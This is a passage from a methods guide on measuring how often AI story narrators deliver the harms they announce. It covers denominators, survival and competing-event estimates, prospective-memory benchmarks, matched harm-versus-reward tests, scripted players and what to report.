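Another copy of the story can replace the warning with a cold wind at the toll-gate, to test whether any annotator opens an entry for a detail that only adds atmosphere. Human annotators should read the same copies as the models, without knowing which passages were planted. The analyst excludes the planted passages from the final results.

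Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If an annotator gets 27 of 30 plants right, the true success rate on plants could plausibly be from about 74 to 97 percent. Plants are also likely to be clearer than the narrator's own announcements, so the success rate on those announcements may be lower.

For the human review, the project draws random samples from three groups: entries the model settled, entries it left unsettled, and turns on which it opened no entry. The reviewers give their own answers before they see the model's. Because the samples are random, the project can use them to estimate the model's errors in each group. If reviewers read 90 of 900 turns without entries and find three missed announcements, the model probably missed about 30 in those 900 turns, though a sample that small gives only a rough estimate. At least two people should review part of each group independently, and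 the project should calculate their agreement before they discuss any differences.

It is also safer if the checking model and the narrator come from different companies. Wan and Chen warn that judge models can favour text from their own family, and the judge they used was related to one of the two models that wrote the stories. A checker with the same tendencies as the narrator might also fail to flag a magistrate who forgives every thief.

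These checks should determine which jobs the model gets. If the model tracks known entries well but misses many planted announcements, people should open the entries and let the model track them. If it keeps mistaking preparations for deliveries even when it has an explicit trigger, a person needs to read every unsettled entry through to the end of the session.

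## Turning ledgers into rates and explaining them

Once annotators have passed these checks, an analyst can combine their ledgers and compare narrators. The results depend heavily on the denominator the analyst chooses and the treatment of entries still open when a session ended.

### Five measures

The definitions below are proposals. The last column applies them to the audited 60-turn session, with a tracking window of ten opportunities.

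| Measure | What the analyst counts | Divided by | The thief's session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcements per 100 turns | Ledger entries | Turns, with the result multiplied by 100 | 4 in 60 turns, or 6.7 |
| Delivery within the window | Harms delivered at full strength before the window ends | Entries that came due | 0 of 3 |
| Weakened delivery | Harms delivered in weaker form | Entries that came due | 0 of 3 |
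| Indefinite deferral | Entries whose window ran out without an adequate reason | Entries that came due | 1 of 3 |
| Off-screen share | Outcomes coded as report or gap | Entries the narrator delivered, weakened or withdrew | 1 of 2 |

The cut might have festered, but the player cleaned it first, so that consequence never came due. Dividing by all four entries would count it against the narrator, even though the player prevented the harm. A consequence delivered early does count as having come due, because leaving it out would penalise the narrator for being prompt.

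The narrator withdrew the other two due harms, the loss of a hand and the brother's hanging, so the analyst should also report the withdrawn share. Three due entries are far too few for a percentage, so an analyst would normally combine entries from many sessions first.

A narrator can improve its delivery rate by announcing fewer harms. Suppose it announces 20 harms per 100 turns, all of them come due, and it delivers 12. After its developer trains it to deliver the harms it announces, it announces 4 per 100 turns and delivers them all. Its delivery rate has risen from 60 to 100 percent, but the player faces a third as many delivered harms. Reporting deliveries per 100 turns alongside the delivery rate would show the drop from 12 to 4.

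The narrator could get a similar improvement by announcing only small fines or by attaching its threats to conditions that never arise. The analyst should therefore also report the average severity of announced harms, the share of entries that came due, and the auditor's separate list of unannounced harms.

### Estimating delivery when sessions end early

Ten entries, each from a different session, have come due, and the narrator could deliver the harm on any turn after that. The narrator delivers three of them, 2, 5 and 8 turns after they came due. The player cancels one after 4 turns. The other six are still open when their sessions end, after 3, 6, 6, 10, 10 and 10 turns.

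Counting every open entry as a failure gives a delivery rate of 3 in 10, or 30 percent, but this includes the session that stopped after three turns, where the harm might have come on the fourth. Dropping the open entries raises the rate to 3 in 4, or 75 percent, but excludes the three entries that the narrator left open for ten turns, which are the best evidence that it fails to deliver consequences.

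Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a trial before anyone knows how their illness turned out. They often use the *Kaplan-Meier estimate*, which counts each case for as long as someone was able to follow it. On each turn with a delivery, the analyst multiplies the share still undelivered by

1 − *d* / *n*

where *d* is the number of entries delivered on that turn and *n* is the number that the analyst was still following just before it.

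| Turns after the due point | What happens | Entries still followed | Share still undelivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One delivery | 10 | 9/10 = 0.900 |
| 3 | One session ends | 9 | 0.900 |
| 4 | The player cancels one entry | 8 | 0.900 |
| 5 | One delivery | 7 | 0.900 × 6/7 = 0.771 |
| 6 | Two sessions end | 6 | 0.771 |
| 8 | One delivery | 4 | 0.771 × 3/4 = 0.579 |
| 10 | Three sessions end | 3 | 0.579 |

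By turn 8, the estimated delivery rate is 1 − 0.579, or about 42 percent. The last delivery adds 19 percentage points, compared with 10 for the first, because each entry remaining by then also represents some that the analyst could no longer follow.

This calculation treats the cancelled entry as if its session had ended while the collectors might still have come. But if the thief has repaid Varga, the collectors have no reason to come. Statisticians call an outcome that rules out the one of interest a *competing event*. To account for competing events, the analyst moves part of the open share into a separate column when the player cancels an entry.

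| Turns after the due point | Delivered | Cancelled by the player | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 4 | 10% | 11.25% | 78.75% |
| 5 | 21.25% | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| 8 | 38.1% | 11.25% | 50.6% |

On turn 4, for example, the player cancels one of the eight entries still in play, so an eighth of the open 90 percent moves to the cancelled column. On turn 8, the narrator delivers one of the last four, so a quarter of the open 67.5 percent moves to the delivered column. The estimated delivery rate is now about 38 percent.

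The 38 percent figure describes what players met, so it is usually the better one to report. The 42 percent figure estimates what would have happened if nobody had cancelled any harms. It could allow a fairer comparison between narrators whose players cancel harms at different rates, but only if the cancelled harms would have been as likely to arrive as the others.

With a window of ten opportunities, the three entries that stayed open for ten turns count as indefinitely deferred unless the text gives an adequate reason. The entries that ended after 3, 6 and 6 turns are censored. Nothing is delivered after turn 8, so the estimated share of entries that reach the end of the window unsettled is still about 51 percent.

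### How uncertain the estimate is

Ten entries are too few to estimate a narrator's delivery rate precisely. A standard formula for the uncertainty adds up *d* / (*n*(*n* − *d*)) over the three deliveries, which gives 1/90 + 1/42 + 1/12, or 0.118. The standard error is the square root of that sum multiplied by the share still undelivered, or 0.344 × 0.579 = 0.20. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 42 percent, from about 3 to 81 percent. A version of the formula that works better in small samples gives about 15 to 85 percent. Both intervals are much wider than the gap between the 42 and 38 percent estimates.

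The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that entries in sessions that ended early had the same prospects as those in sessions that continued. That may be false if players leave because nothing happens. More data would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't remove this bias.

Players who leave early can bias the estimated delivery rate. Suppose 100 sessions have one due entry each, and the narrator will deliver the harm on turn 8 in 50 of them and never in the other 50. In 40 of the sessions where the harm will never arrive, the player gets bored and leaves on turn 6. On turn 8 the analyst is following only 60 entries, and the narrator delivers 50 of them, so the estimated rate is 83 percent instead of the true 50 percent. If players instead leave just before a severe harm, the estimate is too low, because the analyst loses sessions in which the harm was about to arrive.

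An analyst can show how much this could matter by calculating the lowest and highest possible rates. In the ten-entry example, three sessions ended before the window did. The rate is 30 percent if the narrator would have delivered none of those three harms within ten turns, and 60 percent if it would have delivered all three. Calculating these limits requires no assumption about why players left. If the range is too wide to be useful, the study needs players who stay until the window ends.

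### Why length distorts counts of abandoned threads

Session length can distort a rate even when nobody leaves early. Wan and Chen had a version of this problem when comparing stories of 10,000 and 100,000 words. The judge model looked for abandoned plot elements in the whole story and for other errors in the last 10,000 words or so, but the calculation divided the number of abandoned elements by the length of that final section. The longer stories had about ten times as much text in which to drop a thread, but their counts were divided by about the same length.

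Between 10,000 and 100,000 words, abandoned elements rose from 5.1 to 11.8 percent of errors reported in NSTAgent's stories with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 15.0 to 26.4 percent with GPT-5.6 Luna. Wan and Chen point out the distortion, and the result of their main comparison held when they repeated it without abandoned elements.

The choice of denominator can reverse the trend. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the count per 10,000 words of the final section rose from 1.02 at the shorter length to 1.90 at the longer one. At the longer length, that section is four of 40 chapters, or about a tenth of the story. Dividing by the whole story would give about 0.19, so the rate would fall by about four fifths instead of nearly doubling. Neither rate accounts for how many threads the stories had opened, so a ledger divides by entries that came due.

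Even that rate can depend on session length if the analyst ignores censoring. For example, a narrator might never deliver any consequences, with one harm coming due every tenth turn. In a 20-turn session, harms come due on turns 10 and 20, but only the first reaches the end of its ten-turn window, so one of the two counts as indefinitely deferred. In a 60-turn session, five of the six harms count. The raw share rises from 50 to 83 percent even though the narrator behaves the same way in both sessions. The Kaplan-Meier estimate avoids this because it accounts for how long the analyst could follow each entry.

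### Remembering an intention and acting on it

A low delivery rate doesn't show why the harms failed to arrive. The narrator may avoid hurting the player, or it may fail to act on anything it planned some time ago. Acting on such plans requires what psychologists call *prospective memory*, which means remembering to do something at the right moment without a prompt. It differs from *retrospective memory*, which means recalling a fact when asked.

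*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests both abilities on the same conversations. In one example, a user mentions early on that a cello is in the trunk of a taxi. Much later the user writes, "I've arrived." The model passes if it warns the user about the cello without being asked. The benchmark has 1,265 of these delayed tasks, which cover forgotten objects, deadlines, personal rules, interrupted activities and unsafe shortcuts in code. It also has 440 matching recall questions, such as where the cello is.

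GPT-4o answered at least 98 percent of the recall questions correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes. It acted correctly on the same information over 90 percent of the time when the conversation contained little more than the two crucial messages, but under 40 percent of the time at 100,000 tokens. A version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before it answers fell from 96 to 44 percent.

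If a narrator can recall exactly what the fence predicted but never sends the collectors, that doesn't show it is sparing the thief. GPT-4o also had good recall but didn't act when only a harmless reminder was at stake.

Unrelated requests make the problem worse. When the user's final message also contained one, GPT-4o's success on conversations of ordinary length fell from 63 to 22 percent. Players ask for something on almost every turn, so a narrator that is describing the rented room may overlook the new moon.

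Newer models did better on the standard tasks. GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, acted on 98 percent of them, and on 93 percent at 40,000 tokens. But Zhang and colleagues also included control conversations in which no warning was needed, for instance because the user had already dealt with the risk. GPT-5.2 handled only 44 percent of these correctly, while GPT-4o, which acted less often, handled 83 percent correctly.

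A narrator with the same habit might send the collectors even after the thief has repaid Varga. That would be a wrongful delivery, and counting only kept promises would miss it. An analyst should also report the share of cancelled harms that the narrator imposed anyway.

### Acting at the right time

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) emphasizes timing more. An AI agent works through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, picks one of three everyday activities, and can carry out tasks from a menu that mixes real tasks with decoys. Each of the 81 scored tasks has a trigger, much as announcements do. For example, the agent has to take asthma medication at 21:00 and book an appointment when a slot opens. It often has to check a hidden clock, inbox or appointment page to find out that a task is due. Some tasks carry over to a later day, and later messages cancel or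 reschedule others.

Their main score combines missed tasks and mistaken actions:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of due tasks the agent did at the right step, *FP* the number of actions it took that weren't due, and *FN* the number of due tasks it failed to do at that step. An agent would not score well if it did everything on the menu at every step, because *FP* would be high, or if it hardly ever acted, because *FN* would be high. The scoring software also records tasks done slightly late separately from those never done, as a ledger should.

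Liu and Gabriel ran eight models in eight setups each. A plain agent averaged 60.0 percent. The best setup, which let the agent turn on periodic reminders to check its sources of information, averaged 65.1 percent. In their summary, they attribute that average to an agent running GPT-5.4, but that agent scored 79.1 percent in that setup. No setup averaged more than 50 percent on tasks that carried over to a later day, or on tasks that a later message had changed. All the runs used the same simulated week, so the comparison between models is fair, but it is unclear how much the scores would change with a different week.

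These scores are already out of date. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested software that keeps a list of pending intentions, checks whether new events make any of them due, and removes finished or withdrawn ones. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on PM-Bench rose from 52 to 76 percent, although the software also gave the model lessons drawn from the scorer's feedback after each simulated day. GPT-4o, which got no such feedback, rose from 48 to 70 percent. The list alone may explain little of these gains, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only about two points when the software discarded its pending intentions at every new event.

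None of these studies tested a narrator, whose delayed actions can cause trouble, such as sending collectors, while an assistant's warning helps the user. This difference makes the benchmarks a useful baseline, because they show how often models miss delayed actions when they have no harm to avoid. To show that a narrator softens its stories, we need evidence that it misses harms more often than it misses comparable harmless events.

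### Comparing announced harms with announced rewards

Threatened harms can be compared with announced rewards, which annotators already list separately. Comparing those that happen to occur in ordinary sessions could mislead, because a reward might come due on the next turn and a threat thirty turns later. Players are also likely to ask about money they were promised, which reminds the narrator of it, but unlikely to ask about debt collectors who are after them.

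A planned test can avoid both problems by changing only a few words between two versions of a session. In one version, a messenger says on turn 18, "Your uncle's men will come at the new moon to collect the two hundred crowns you owe him." In the other, they will come "to pay the two hundred crowns he owes you." The speaker, date, sum, passage length and the player's later inputs are the same in both. Neither version involves violence, so a rule against graphic scenes can't explain a difference in the results.

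The analyst then adds a recall question and a reminder. For the recall question, someone copies the session at the due point and asks the narrator in the copy what the messenger said about the new moon. If the narrator can't answer, it has lost the information. If it recalls harms and rewards equally well but delivers fewer of the harms, poor recall can't explain the gap.

In a further set of copies, the software adds a reminder to the narrator's instructions on the turn when the event comes due, such as "The event the messenger announced is now due." The wording is the same for harms and rewards and doesn't specify an outcome. The extension probe, by contrast, starts after a session has ended.

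Suppose each row below comes from a different narrator that answers nearly all the recall questions correctly.

| Harms, no reminder | Rewards, no reminder | Harms, reminded | Rewards, reminded | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 90% | 92% | It fails to act on delayed events of either kind |
| 40% | 85% | 45% | 95% | It avoids imposing harm even when it has a reminder |
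| 40% | 85% | 90% | 95% | It will impose harm, but seldom does so unprompted |
| 40% | 65% | 65% | 90% | Both problems are present |

In the last row, the reminder raises the rate for both kinds of event by 25 points, and better prospective memory might fix that part of the shortfall. The remaining 25-point gap between harms and rewards is more likely due to softening.

The third row is the hardest to interpret. With a reminder, the narrator acts on harms nearly as often as rewards, so it doesn't refuse to impose harm. Without one, it acts on far more rewards than harms, and a player would experience a softened story. The remedy may be to add a list of due events rather than retrain the narrator to be harsher.

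The wording and timing of a reminder matter. In PM-Bench, automatically reminding the agent every 30 simulated minutes to check its sources, without naming a task, lowered the average score from 60.0 to 57.8 percent and raised the number of mistaken actions across the eight models from 199 to 489. In TriggerBench, GPT-4.1's success at tracking objects and other changes rose from 57 to 100 percent when the user asked early on for a warning if they forgot something. A general instruction to follow through on announced consequences would therefore make a useful third condition. More memory is not a substitute for any of these, since HiAgent reduced contradictions without raising delivery.

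The comparison can still go wrong if the events aren't equally easy to narrate. Paying a debt takes about as much space as collecting one, but a knife fight takes more than a gift. A narrator might also have good storytelling reasons to postpone a threat but not a payment. Calculating the gap at several window lengths would help with this.

### Scripted players

A scripted player is a fixed list of inputs that the analyst writes before the test. Every narrator receives the same inputs, which include no questions about the uncle and continue until the window ends. This removes the bias in the 100-session example, because the analyst decides when each session stops.

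The analyst can also give every narrator the same opening, up to and including the announcement. All narrators then start with the same number of promises, so one that normally announces very little gains no advantage from doing so. Measuring how much each narrator announces still requires free play.

The main difficulty is that the narrators' replies soon diverge. If the script has the thief bar the door on turn 22, but one narrator has already moved the thief to a ship, the input makes no sense. Short scripts of neutral inputs, like those in the extension probe, are more likely to fit every narrator's story. For longer sessions, a language model can play the character under fixed instructions, as it did in NCP-Bench, though it may tend to keep the character out of trouble.

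Before using a script, the analyst should confirm that delivery would be possible throughout. Liu and Gabriel ran a similar check, accepting their simulated week only after a program with perfect timing had completed every task that hadn't been cancelled. For a story, a person can read the script to check that the thief stays within reach of the uncle's men.

Some scripts should have the player act to avert the harm, for instance by sending the uncle his money on turn 20. These would show whether a narrator that delivers every threat on the passive scripts is ignoring what players do. Scripted results should also be compared with results from ordinary sessions, because real players plead, bargain and complain, and a narrator that is firm with a scripted player may still give way to them.

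### Entries from the same session

Entries from one session tend to succeed or fail together. If a story about a robbery turns into a romance on turn 30, the collectors, the magistrate and the uncle's men may all disappear at once. A hundred entries from five sessions therefore contain much less information than a hundred entries from separate sessions.

A common approximation divides the number of entries by

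1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of entries per session and *ρ* measures how alike entries from the same session are, from 0 for no more alike than any others to 1 for identical. With 20 entries per session and a *ρ* of 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, so the hundred entries are worth about 21 independent ones. An analyst who ignored this would report intervals less than half as wide as they should be.

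A practical solution is to treat the session as the unit. The analyst randomly draws as many sessions as the collection contains, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the recalculated rates gives the interval. This works poorly with only a few sessions. Runs of the same script also resemble each other, so 50 scripts run twice are usually more informative than two scripts run 50 times.

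Wan and Chen similarly compared two systems that wrote from the same prompts and outlines, so they calculated the difference in errors for each pair of stories and resampled those differences 10,000 times. Individual stories varied a lot. With 100 stories of 10,000 words from each system, they treated differences below about 0.7 errors per 10,000 words as noise, although the averages were only 6.4 and 9.2.

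Pairing also works for comparing narrators, since two of them can run the same script. Without pairing, detecting a drop in delivery from 75 to 40 percent takes about 30 independent sessions per condition by the usual statistical standards, and detecting a drop from 70 to 60 percent takes about 350. With five measures, several windows and a reminder condition, some differences will look convincing by chance. The analyst should choose one main comparison in advance and correct the others for multiple comparisons.

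### What to report

Another researcher should be able to recalculate every rate from what the analyst publishes. The following list covers the main items:

- The narrator's version, its instructions and any memory software.
- The number of sessions, their lengths, who or what played, and why each session ended.
- The admission rule, the window lengths, and the date on which the analyst fixed them.
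- The number of entries with each status, including censored entries and those that never came due.
- Announcements and deliveries per 100 turns, with the average severity of each.
- Each rate as a fraction as well as a percentage, with an interval that treats sessions as the unit.
- Delivery estimates with cancellation as a competing event, and the two extremes for sessions that ended early.
- Wrongful deliveries, and harms that arrived without an announcement.
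- Results for matched rewards, recall questions and reminders, or a statement that nobody ran them.
- Agreement between annotators, and their accuracy on planted announcements.
- The ledgers themselves, with quotations, and the transcripts if the players agreed to share them.
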